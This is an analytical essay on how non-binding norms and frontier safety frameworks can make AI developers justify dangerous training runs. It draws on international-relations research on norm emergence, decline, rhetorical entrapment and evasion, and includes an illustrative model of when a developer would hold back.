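# Norms that raise the burden of justification for risky AI development

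## What it means to raise the burden of justification

Under a norm that raises the burden of justification, an actor remains free to do something risky but must explain, to people whose opinion matters, why going ahead is acceptable. In AI governance, the risky action is usually training or releasing a more dangerous model. Suppose a company has a model that can help a skilled attacker break into computer networks, and its engineers want to train a stronger one. If no norm applies, the company starts without explaining itself, and nobody finds that odd. Now suppose the company has publicly promised to stop at a certain level of hacking ability until it can show that it can keep such a model secure. No law prevents it from starting, but it now has to publish a case for why it is safe to proceed, or else tell its staff, customers and reporters why it has none.

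Much of the industry has acted more like the company that makes no statement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes many AI labs as lacking openness about their safety measures, testing and governance, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the claims the labs do make.

### Norms, promises and audiences

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, whether or not it is law. This is close to the definition that *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports as generally agreed among political scientists. Because a norm must be shared, nobody can create one just by announcing it. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) gives the example of governments that hack foreign firms for commercial gain. American condemnation of the practice did not create a norm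 against it. A norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries also rejected the practice.

A non-binding commitment is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A single company's promise is not a norm by itself, but it starts to count as part of one when other companies make similar promises and outsiders come to expect them.

The companies in question are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. They make most of their promises about dangerous models in frontier safety frameworks, which are each developer's published rules for testing its models and responding if they prove dangerous. These frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. If a model turns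 out to have a certain dangerous ability, then the developer must have certain protections in place. The "if" half is a capability threshold. For example, OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

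A burden of justification also depends on its audience, meaning the people and bodies whose acceptance or rejection of a reason matters to the actor. For a frontier developer these might be staff, customers, investors, voters, courts or allied governments. The idea is close to accountability as studied in public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a company's own promise can be enough to start the relationship. A developer that publishes a safety report nobody questions has been transparent but not accountable in this sense. A burden of justification goes further than Bovens's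 accountability, which applies after the fact, because a developer may also owe its reasons beforehand. For a dangerous training run, that may be the only time the reasons are of much use.

When an actor departs from a norm for a reason the audience accepts, the actor suffers little for it. Such reasons are called accepted excuses, and a norm's effect depends heavily on how many of them there are.

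### Four things it resembles

A legal burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and a judge applies it to a known standard. A burden of justification has no judge or fixed standard, and different audiences can disagree about whether the same reasons are good enough. Both burdens can arise in the same dispute. In 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including commitments to test the security of their systems and to report publicly on what those systems can do. According to Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, these promises strengthen the position of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which has power over deceptive business practices. If a company skipped the tests and the agency sued, the company would have to explain itself to the public, but the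 agency would have to prove the deception in court. The promise is "non-binding" only in the narrow sense that no court could order the tests because of the promise alone. A court might well penalise the company for misleading people about them.

A flat prohibition, or taboo, leaves no reasons to weigh, and an actor harms itself merely by arguing for an exception. Herzog (2026), in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, calls the nuclear taboo the most prominent of the norms that limit weapons, but even this example does not cleanly separate a taboo from a burden of justification. The taboo covers only use. Governments that own nuclear weapons openly defend owning them on grounds of deterrence, so possession carries a burden of justification. Even for use, one possible excuse survives: in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear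 weapons when its own survival was at stake. It is probably better to think of a taboo as the far end of a scale, where no or almost no excuses are accepted.

The precautionary principle is harder to separate from a raised burden of justification, because some versions of it also require the proponent of a risky activity to show that it is safe. But its core concerns uncertainty. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The two ideas nearly merge in the case of cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?*, argues that the definition of these weapons in the 2008 treaty against them essentially reversed the burden of proof, because the negotiators had started from a broad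 ban and left governments to argue for each exclusion. It was uncertain at the time how many of the explosives fail to go off and remain a danger to civilians, but even a government with perfect data on failure rates would have had to justify the remaining harm. The two ideas are easier to distinguish for AI. A developer might defend a training run by arguing that a rival would otherwise get there first, and an audience may accept that justification even though it does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about harm.

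Last, a financial penalty requires someone to pay money, but often not to explain themselves. The best-known example is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tracked how many parents arrived late at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged ten shekels per child for a delay of more than ten minutes, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Those six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and nearly 19 after they dropped it. Late arrivals did not rise in this way at the four centres that never charged a fine.

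Gneezy and Rustichini's leading explanation is that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine taught them that nothing worse was coming. Many readers instead conclude that payment replaced guilt. On either reading, a small known price displaced a vague obligation that had partly restrained lateness. The result may not be robust. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, presented the same situation to survey respondents as a written scenario. Fines reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves, and their moral judgements of lateness did not shift in the way the original explanation requires. People's predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than observed lateness, so the question is open. Either way, a fine differs from a burden of justification, because even a fine that deters lateness lets the person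 who pays it avoid giving reasons.

### The argument

The case for thinking that non-binding norms can restrain dangerous AI development comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The commitment is definite enough for outsiders to recognise a departure.
2. Outsiders notice departures and demand reasons.
3. Accepted excuses are scarce.
4. Going ahead without an accepted excuse costs the actor more than restraint would.

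Therefore, the actor holds back.

The first premise rules out much of what companies and governments sign. Finnemore distinguishes norms from principles, which can state a goal without specifying who must do what to reach it. Signatories like principles partly because vagueness lets them fudge their obligations, while specific duties for specific actors invite scrutiny. No outsider can catch a company breaking a promise to "develop AI responsibly", but one could catch it breaking a promise to delay a training run until named protections are in place.

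Even a precise promise needs monitoring, and outsiders may not learn that a training run has begun because it happens inside the company. How few acceptable excuses a developer has depends on its audience. Investors may welcome an explanation that appals the safety staff, and the developer has some freedom to choose which group it addresses.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least built-in support. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of research on international AI agreements, observes that non-binding mechanisms have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes it easier to attract participants. Any penalty therefore has to come from outside the commitment, such as resignations, lost contracts, or a legislature starting to draft a statute.

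A rough inequality shows how the premises combine. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders recognise a departure and press for reasons, *q* the chance that the audience accepts the excuse, *L* the loss to the actor if it does not, and *R* the cost of restraint, such as months of delay and the revenue that goes with them. An actor that only counts costs will hold back when

*p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *R*.

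Say that outsiders catch half of all departures and the audience accepts four excuses in five. Then the loss has to be more than ten times the cost of restraint before it deters anything. If the audience accepts only two excuses in five, a little over three times is enough. Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier developer, and what moves the actor is its own guess at them, which may be wrong. Still, because the terms multiply, a norm with one very weak premise fails even if the other three are in good order. (An actor that holds back out of conviction needs none of this arithmetic. The argument is for the ones that would rather go ahead.)

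### Changed words and changed conduct

In the 1990s the United States government repeatedly explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink read the explanations as proof that it recognised an emerging norm against the weapon, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. The inference seems right, but the government was still defending its use of the mines. Finnemore and Sikkink are careful to measure the strength of a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to affect. This is necessary because if restraint were part of what we meant by a norm, the claim that norms produce restraint would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

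The same is true of AI companies that have learned to speak of thresholds and safeguards. Their vocabulary is decent evidence that a norm exists, but showing that the norm has changed what they do requires three more things. The company must give something up, which it does not do by delaying a product that was not ready anyway. It must cite the commitment as its reason, preferably in records made before there was any public credit to gain. And no other explanation should be enough on its own to account for the act.

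Evidence most often fails to meet the requirement about rival explanations. Finnemore and Sikkink contrast two writers on morality in world politics. E. H. Carr illustrated claims about the moral character of ordinary people with anecdotes, which left his work open to the charge of wishful thinking. David Lumsdaine, writing on foreign aid, worked out what competing explanations would predict and then collected evidence to decide among them. When a developer halts a training run, the rival explanations include a run that was going badly, a shortage of computing power and fear of a lawsuit. These reasons can also be mixed with the commitment itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a two-week pause in some training, cites both a security incident and early signs that a model had reached a threshold. An analyst would then need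 to ask whether the incident alone would have led to the same pause.

This test will miss some successes, because actors stop debating a norm once they have fully absorbed it. A company that never considers a reckless training run makes no sacrifice to avoid one and has no reason to cite the norm. A lack of evidence that conduct changed is therefore a weaker sign that a norm failed than evidence that conduct stayed the same.

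### Tactic or norm

In practice, someone has to demand a justification, and it matters whether they must do so afresh each time. In *Reversing the Burden of Proof*, a short post written after a meeting with disarmament practitioners, Charli Carpenter (2012) noticed that they often spoke of shifting the burden from advocates, who had to prove that a weapon caused serious humanitarian harm, to governments, who would have to prove that it did not. (In the terms used here, this is a burden of justification, since no court was involved.) Richard Price had already documented this shift for landmines, and John Borrie had done so for cluster munitions in UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm*, a history that includes a chapter on it. But Carpenter thought that campaigners were using it as a tactic, one weapon at a time, and wondered what would happen if they pressed for it as a norm. Governments would then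 have to document the harm their weapons do and justify their use regularly, whether or not anyone was campaigning.

The closest example Carpenter found was a campaign to make states count the dead in armed conflicts and report the figures internationally. Its main purpose was to give victims dignity and recognition. Carpenter conjectured that the campaign, then unfinished, might also reverse the burden of justification for weapons in general if it succeeded, but offered no case in which such a general reversal had worked.

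The distinction matters for the second premise because a tactic depends on campaigners to notice each departure and object to it, and they run out of money and attention. A standing norm makes the demand for justification routine, though the answers may become perfunctory. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders proposes something like a standing norm for AI, under which nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and the bare minimum is a case that evaluates the risk as thoroughly as possible. Frontier safety frameworks already work partly this way, since their thresholds apply to each new model without a campaign to invoke them. In Carpenter's example, however, states would have reported their dead to other states, whereas a developer can test its own model against a threshold it wrote and report first to its own management.

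## How norms emerge, spread and weaken

An established norm usually begins as a campaign. The standard account of how a campaign becomes a norm is Finnemore and Sikkink's 1998 "life cycle", which they based mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war. They divide the cycle into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argue that different people drive each stage, with different motives and methods.

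### From campaign to habit

New norms begin with norm entrepreneurs, the people and organisations that campaign for a new standard of behaviour. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war. Dunant's group could not compel them to stop, so it had to persuade them that protecting medics and the wounded was right and compatible with their war aims. Such campaigning can bring ostracism or legal punishment, and Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very difficult to explain why people do it without referring to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea.

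Campaigners also need an organisation to work from, and its staff affect which norms they can promote. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. In most cases, supporters then have to get the norm written into the rules of international bodies. Those rules define what counts as a violation, which supports the argument's first premise, that outsiders can recognise a departure from the norm.

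Once enough important states hold the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade follows, in which other states adopt it quickly. Governments that already hold the norm press the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions, and international organisations and campaign networks join in. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments give way partly for legitimacy, since their own citizens judge them by what other countries say about them. Governments also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. A government can act on these motives without believing in the norm. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 countries did so without it.

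At the internalisation stage, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate whether to comply. This happens partly through habit and partly through professional training. Doctors learn to value life above all else, soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals, and both take those values into the agencies that employ them.

### Who owes the reasons

The duty to give reasons shifts as a norm moves through Finnemore and Sikkink's stages, although they do not build the stages around justification. At first, campaigners must give the reasons. Dunant had to explain why an army should give up a captured surgeon, when generals could keep one without explanation. During a cascade, the holdouts must explain themselves, as the American government did over its landmines in Korea. After internalisation, nobody asks for reasons because nobody is breaking the norm. Anyone who then does break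 it must justify doing so, and others will accept hardly any justification.

This means that *q* in the earlier rough inequality, the chance that the audience accepts an excuse, should fall as a norm moves through the cycle. A campaign to make AI developers justify dangerous training runs starts in Dunant's position wherever the audience sees training a model as an ordinary business decision.

### A third of states, and the right ones

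Finnemore and Sikkink's numerical claim is modest. They say that tipping rarely occurs before one-third of all the states in the system have adopted the norm. This makes a third something like a minimum, and does not imply that a norm with a third of states behind it will spread. In the case of suffrage, it took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, which was about a third of the states then in existence. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. (The landmine ban had a similar share of states behind it when adoption took off in 1997.)

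The spread of a norm also depends on which states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink count a state as "critical" if the norm's purpose is compromised without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain, which both produced them, were much closer to being critical. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

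The number of states behind a norm can be a poor guide to its strength. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) discusses two examples. Under the "responsibility to protect", a state must protect its population from genocide and similar crimes, and other states must step in if it fails. United Nations members adopted this by consensus in 2005, yet years later some scholars still doubted that it was a norm at all. The ban on commercial whaling never had a third of the world's states behind it, because the International Whaling Commission had few members. But by the end of the 1980s every former whaling state except Norway had approved the ban, and nobody was whaling commercially. American threats of sanctions had a good deal to do with that, so peer pressure was not the only cause.

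A more basic difficulty is that analysts identify tipping points after the fact. The 1930 date for suffrage, for example, comes from a statistical study published in 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when they will. Explanations can therefore be circular, since an analyst can always say that a stalled norm lacked a critical mass. The idea of critical states is easier to test. Before a campaign begins, an analyst can list the countries that make landmines or hunt whales, and later check whether the outcome depended on them.

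### What the model leaves out

The original cycle ends at internalisation and has no stage for decline. *Death to Norms* (2012), a Duck of Minerva blog post on this gap, also describes a "nice norm" bias in the research, the tendency of scholars to study norms they approve of. Finnemore and Sikkink do discuss one failure alongside the successes, which is a small sample. It is the international temperance campaign, and many of its organisers had also campaigned against slavery and for suffrage.

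Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute scholars' neglect of norm decline to the academic politics of the 1990s, when they had to convince a sceptical discipline that norms mattered at all and contested norms seemed to weaken their case. Finnemore and Wendt, in *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, also recall intense scepticism and accept that early work emphasised structure more than process.

The model also treats a norm's meaning as settled once international bodies have written it down. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that this leaves no room for people to reinterpret a norm later, and that the model confines entrepreneurs to the opening stage and gives domestic politics less and less of a role. Later research they review added organised opponents. "Antipreneurs" defend the status quo against a new norm, and "saboteurs" undermine an existing one.

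Conduct can also drift without any dispute. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence point out in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* that outside observers see marked changes in what United Nations peacekeepers do, including when they may use force, while practitioners often describe continuity. People who don't believe their conduct has changed will not volunteer reasons for the change.

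### Torture and the question of decline

Much of the debate about how norms decline has concerned torture, which was subject to one of the strongest international prohibitions before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) called members of the Bush administration "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary tool against terrorism. McKeown argued that they succeeded at home, where many Americans came to accept torture, and that any further torture by liberal states might well cause a crisis in the international norm.

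Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, looked for that international damage in treaty records, leaked American diplomatic cables and yearly torture scores for 202 countries. No state withdrew from the main treaties against torture, and none declared the norm dead. Average torture scores had worsened during the 1980s but stayed roughly flat after 2000. However, torture rose in the forty countries whose governments actively helped the CIA's secret detention programme, relative to the rest. Before 2001, the averages of the two groups had not differed significantly. The governments chose whether to take part, so something else about them may explain the rise, but the groups' similar starting points make this less likely.

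The cables also report a European Union official saying in 2004 that Sudan's government had borrowed the American concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its own actions. In Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade, states copy one another's compliance with a norm. This looks like a small-scale version of the reverse, in which one state copies another's excuse for not complying.

Panke and Petersohn (2016) ask in *Norm challenges and norm death* when a successful challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits it. In earlier work on cases including mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, they argued that norms start to disappear when violations go unpunished. The 2016 study, which uses six cases, finds that when a norm is not part of an international negotiating system, challengers contest it by breaking it. A company's voluntary pledge is not part of such a system either, so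 if the finding carries over, companies can be expected to challenge these pledges by breaking them.

### Arguing about the case or about the rule

Open disagreement need not weaken a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes about a norm's application (whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there) from disputes about its validity (whether anyone should be bound by it at all).

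In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military government rejected foreign help, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner invoked the responsibility to protect. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute made the norm more precise by establishing that it does not generally cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive injuries to its people.

The norm against commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. The 1982 moratorium left exemptions for aboriginal subsistence and for science, and for years the disputes were mostly about those exemptions. Japan went to great lengths to present its hunt as lawful research. During the 1990s, whaling states increasingly attacked the ban itself. They argued that its supporters had justified it as a temporary measure while whale numbers were uncertain, and that some species, such as the minke, were no longer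 endangered. Several Caribbean and African states joined them in defending a right to use natural resources sustainably. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute the shift partly to aggressive campaigning and threats of sanctions, which turned whaling into a matter of principle, and partly to the lack of any body that could settle disputes.

This distinction determines who has to justify what. As long as Japan called its hunt research, it accepted that hunting needed a justification. When a government asks why whales should be off limits at all, defenders of the ban have to justify it again, as if the norm were still emerging. Similarly, a developer that says its model has not reached a capability threshold is arguing about how the norm applies, while one that says thresholds are a bad way to manage risk shifts the burden of justification back to its critics.

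Whaling practices changed more slowly than the argument about whaling. Norway and Iceland had resumed commercial whaling by 2012, but they caught only 516 minke whales between them that year. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling as well.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later examined six cases and reached a similar conclusion, but added that disputes over application do harm if they become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, disputes turned to validity because of how fair the challengers thought the international institutions were. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power was what mattered.

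It can be hard to tell at the time which kind of dispute is under way. American officials said publicly that the United States did not torture, and much of the debate was about definitions, but government lawyers argued internally that the president could authorise torture whatever the law said. Schmidt and Sikkink call this "covert validity contestation". People who hear only the public arguments will think the norm is more secure than it is.

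### The reply from the model's defenders

Finnemore and Sikkink arguably claimed less than their critics suggest. They wrote that completing the cycle is not inevitable and that many norms never reach a tipping point. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, keeps the model as a powerful aid to thinking but revises its last stage. In the revised model, people still contest internalised norms, compliance is not almost automatic, and regression is a fourth stage.

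Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, dispute claims that norms have died. They re-examine the norms on torture, mercenaries, submarine warfare and declarations of war, and find that states modified or replaced them, or that the norms became obsolete. They argue that norms can survive even high levels of non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of norms. Norms can also revive. *How Norms Die*, an essay on torture and assassination in American security policy, suggests that President Obama arguably revived the norm against torture in 2009 by moving to prohibit cruel treatment of detainees. Percy and Sandholtz's work only partly supports the life cycle model, however, because they also reject the idea that a single norm has a life of its own.

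The argument that norms survive is persuasive, but a surviving norm may restrain governments less than it used to. When a government narrows the definition of torture, the norm against torture survives, but interrogators are now allowed to do things that used to be forbidden. If the audience goes along with the change, it has in effect accepted a new excuse. For a norm that is supposed to make acceptable reasons hard to find, that may be as damaging as disappearing altogether.

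### When only a few actors count

A few companies and two states, the United States and China, hold most of the capability that matters for dangerous AI. Suppose that 65 of the 193 members of the United Nations, just over a third, pledge to allow no training run above some capability threshold without proof that the developer can secure the model. If none of the 65 is home to a frontier developer, the pledge changes no training run. The norm life cycle's idea of critical actors therefore applies here, but its one-third figure does not.

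How many critical actors can reject a norm without defeating its purpose depends on the kind of harm. Each country that gives up landmines prevents some injuries, whatever the United States does. But if the aim is that nobody trains a certain kind of model, a single developer can defeat it. If five developers each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would hold back is only 59 per cent. In practice, their decisions would affect one another, because a developer can use the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway if even one rival refuses to hold back, but loses that excuse if they all do. Restraint would therefore probably arrive or collapse rather suddenly.

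The pressures behind a cascade also look weaker in such a small group, since two rival governments have no majority to conform to. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states insecure about their reputation to embrace new norms most eagerly. If companies behave the same way, the most eager signatories may be the ones with the least to give up. Professional training could matter more, since engineers who regard some training runs as unacceptable take that view from one employer to the next.

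Collecting signatures can backfire. Environmental groups helped bring non-whaling countries into the whaling commission to reach the three-quarters majority that the ban required. Japan later recruited members of its own, and the commission became deadlocked. States that can build frontier models might likewise resent a rule made by states that cannot, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that a sense of unfair procedure was behind the turn to disputes over a norm's validity.

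States that can't develop frontier AI can still put pressure on those that do, if they are prepared to impose consequences for departing from a norm. Dutch leaders worried that prisoners captured by their special forces in Afghanistan would end up at Guantanamo Bay, and according to Schmidt and Sikkink, those worries delayed the deployment of Dutch troops by nearly two and a half years. A signatory that would never withhold cooperation like this adds little to the pressure on a frontier developer.

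## How having to give reasons can change conduct

An actor that wants to do something risky can give any reason it likes. Scholars who think that having to give a reason still restrains the actor disagree about why. Some think the actor fears how an audience will respond to a bad reason. Others think that arguing changes what the actor wants, and still others that actors mostly copy their peers and the arguments hardly matter. These explanations depend on different kinds of audience, so a norm that should restrain a company under one explanation might do nothing under another.

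### Held to one's own words

In March 1998 the European Union opened the accession process with ten countries in Central and Eastern Europe and began detailed negotiations with five. Several member governments would have preferred to offer the region only trade and association, and they had more bargaining power than the governments that wanted enlargement. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) argues that they lost because of their own earlier statements. Western European leaders had said for decades that their community was open to Europe's liberal democracies, which required little of them while Soviet power kept the eastern half of the continent out. After 1989 the supporters of enlargement quoted these statements back at them. Schimmelfennig calls this tactic "rhetorical action", the strategic use of shared values by people who also have interests to pursue.

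The reluctant governments ended up in rhetorical entrapment: others could hold them to words they had endorsed, because disowning those words in public would have been costly. Nobody involved had to be sincere. But the audience had to share the values in question, and the governments had to care about their standing with it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used the same tactic on behalf of an application for membership that Ukraine submitted five days after the Russian invasion began, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes. Scholars who have since revisited the theory mostly support it, but warn that the rise of populist and non-liberal parties may limit where it applies. A politician whose voters dislike liberal values loses little by disowning them. (Margarita Petrova explains Britain's turn against cluster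 munitions partly by entrapment too.)

Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, argue that scholars rely too much on persuasion as an explanation, partly because nobody can observe whether a politician has really changed their mind. They propose "rhetorical coercion", in which one side's claim leaves the other without any reply that the public would tolerate. A claim has a frame, which is what the issue is supposed to be about, and implications for policy. An opponent who cannot reject the frame may still be able to dispute the implications, so coercion works only if the opponent can do neither. Krebs and Jackson apply this to the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men serve in the army. Jewish politicians who had themselves tied full citizenship to military service could say little in reply when Druze veterans asked for equal treatment. Coercion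 of this kind depends on a public that both sides have to address, and less on whether the opponent ever made a promise.

### Impartial language, persuasion and imitation

Jon Elster's "Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies" compares the delegates who wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. Even selfish delegates had to appeal to the common good, and Elster thinks this had some effect on what they could ask for. He calls this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers who have appealed to a principle cannot easily drop it when it becomes inconvenient. They also cannot choose a principle that matches their interests too neatly, because listeners will notice the self-interest. A rich delegate who wants only the rich to vote might therefore propose a literacy test, which is a little better because it lets in some of the poor, even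 though the delegate is still acting selfishly.

This works only if listeners are suspicious and speakers don't have too many principles to choose from. In an earlier book, *The Cement of Society*, Elster estimated that a group bargaining over wages has well over a hundred plausible-sounding norms available, and that only an inept or unlucky group would fail to find one that justified a larger share.

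Thomas Risse's "Let's Argue!" (2000) gives arguments themselves a larger role. Risse draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to describe negotiators who are prepared to change their aims if they hear a better argument. One example is a 1990 summit on German unification. President George H. W. Bush argued that under the Helsinki accords, which the Soviet Union had signed, every state could choose its own alliances, so a united Germany could choose NATO. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of Soviet advisers in the room. This kind of persuasion requires listeners who are open to argument and share enough assumptions to recognise a good one. It is also hard to identify after the fact. Gorbachev had already endorsed the Helsinki principle, so this could be entrapment, or he may have agreed because the Soviet Union badly needed Western credit.

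Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in "On Compliance" (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), observe that governments keep most of their treaties most of the time. When they do not, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or staff, and the time it takes to make changes at home. Treaty bodies respond mainly by repeatedly asking governments to explain themselves. If a government has a good reason for falling short, others may offer help or clarify the rule. If it has none, it promises to do better, and officials can check at the next meeting whether it kept that promise. This process requires an expert audience that keeps meeting and a government that wants to remain a member in good standing.

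Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks put the least weight on reasons. In "How to Influence States" (2004) they distinguish persuasion and coercion from acculturation, in which a state adopts the beliefs and behaviour of a group it identifies with. The pressure comes from the state's relationship to the group, and the merits of the norm have little to do with it. All this needs is a group worth belonging to. Its results are often shallow, since a government can copy its neighbours' human rights ministry without giving the ministry anything to do. (The "spiral model" of human rights, which Risse helped develop, puts several of these processes in sequence.)

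The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict once the audience stops watching. An entrapped government should go back to doing what it wanted all along, a persuaded one should keep to its new conduct, and an acculturated one should keep to it for as long as its peers do. The accounts also differ on secrecy. Risse's negotiators may do better in private, where they can change their minds without embarrassment, but entrapment and hypocrisy need an audience. If the Chayeses are right, threats are mostly wasted on governments that are confused or short of staff, whereas entrapment depends on the actor having something to lose.

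Engineers at a frontier developer who have been persuaded that a training run is dangerous would object to it even if no outsider could ever find out. A company that published a safety framework because its rivals had published theirs might keep the document and ignore it. The fourth premise of the argument for non-binding norms, that going ahead without an accepted excuse leaves an actor worse off than restraint would, fits best with Schimmelfennig and with Krebs and Jackson, because the actor it describes would still like to go ahead.

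### An illustrative model

For that kind of actor, the earlier inequality can be turned round, with *G*, the gain from going ahead, in place of the cost of restraint. The chance of being noticed is now *d*, the chance that the audience accepts the excuse is *e*, and *L* is still the loss if it does not. The actor proceeds if

*G* > *d* × (1 − *e*) × *L*.

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the parts interact. The gain is 20 throughout.

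| Situation | *d* | *e* | *L* | Expected cost | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.25 | 50 | 30 | Holds back |
| Better excuse | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50 | 16 | Proceeds |
| Better concealment | 0.4 | 0.25 | 50 | 15 | Proceeds |
| Audience that cares less | 0.8 | 0.25 | 30 | 18 | Proceeds |

At the starting point, the norm looks strong because the expected loss from going ahead is 1.5 times the gain. But the actor goes ahead if the audience becomes even slightly more likely than not to accept the excuse.

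Now suppose the actor can also rewrite the commitment to allow what it wants to do, and that the resulting criticism reduces its payoff by 12. Rewriting leaves the actor 8 better off than restraint would, even at the starting point, where breaking the promise would have left it 10 worse off. So a norm can fail if the actor hides the departure, excuses it, or rewrites the commitment, or if the audience doesn't care.

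Harsher consequences for breaking a promise may not fix a weak norm if companies can rewrite the promise instead. If *L* rose tenfold, breaking the promise would become ruinous, but the loss from rewriting it would still be 12. Harsher consequences might even encourage companies to rewrite sooner. It helps to increase the loss from rewriting, for example by getting a company to promise in advance that it will announce changes early and explain them to the same audience.

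Hiding a departure and excusing it also interfere with each other, which the table does not account for. An audience that discovers a concealed departure will probably not accept an excuse for it. If concealment lowers *d* to 0.4 but also lowers *e* to zero, the expected cost is 20, which equals the gain, so the actor has no net incentive to depart.

The model leaves out persuasion, which would reduce *G* because a persuaded actor wants the thing less. It also includes only two choices, going ahead and holding back. Elster's delegates did something in between, and a developer might too, by training a smaller model than it had planned because it can defend the smaller one.

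### Adapting and evading

The actor's skill also affects *e*. Dixon (2017), in *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms*, studies governments that neither comply with a norm nor openly reject it, but use its content to resist pressure or to make a violation look smaller. Dixon calls this rhetorical adaptation and divides it into four types, which are roughly ignoring the norm (norm disregard), describing events so that the norm does not seem to apply (norm avoidance), arguing about what it covers (norm interpretation) and advertising support for it (norm signalling).

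Dixon's case is Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide, which went through a series of such adaptations over six decades. Turkish officials have argued, for example, that the killings do not meet the legal definition of genocide. In arguing this they accept the norm, as Japan does when it defends its whaling as research. On Schimmelfennig's account, that should give critics something to use against them. Yet Turkey's arguments improved over six decades without leading to official recognition, which makes the case awkward for theories of entrapment.

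Adaptation can also change the norm for everyone. *Rhetorical adaptation, normative resistance and international order-making* traces China's part in shaping the responsibility to protect, up to the intervention in Libya in 2011. China worked traditional norms of sovereignty into the new one, and by taking part it attracted less criticism for obstruction than it might have by opposing the norm outright.

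Búzás studies governments that violate norms but can truthfully say they have broken no law. Laws capture the norms behind them imperfectly, and a government under pressure both to violate a norm and to respect it can use the gap. *Evading international law* defines evasion as intentionally complying with the letter of the law while violating its purpose. Búzás's later book, *Evading International Norms*, draws on more than 160 interviews and examines two cases at length: France's expulsion of Roma immigrants between 2007 and 2017, and the Czech practice, from 1993 to 2017, of placing Roma children in schools for pupils with mild mental disabilities.

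Having to give reasons can change conduct very little. In 2010, a French interior ministry circular told officials to clear illegal camps, starting with those of the Roma. After the press published it, the ministry issued a new version that named no ethnic group, and the expulsions continued. The original would have been hard to defend under laws against racial discrimination. The revision gave the government a respectable justification but required little change in what it did.

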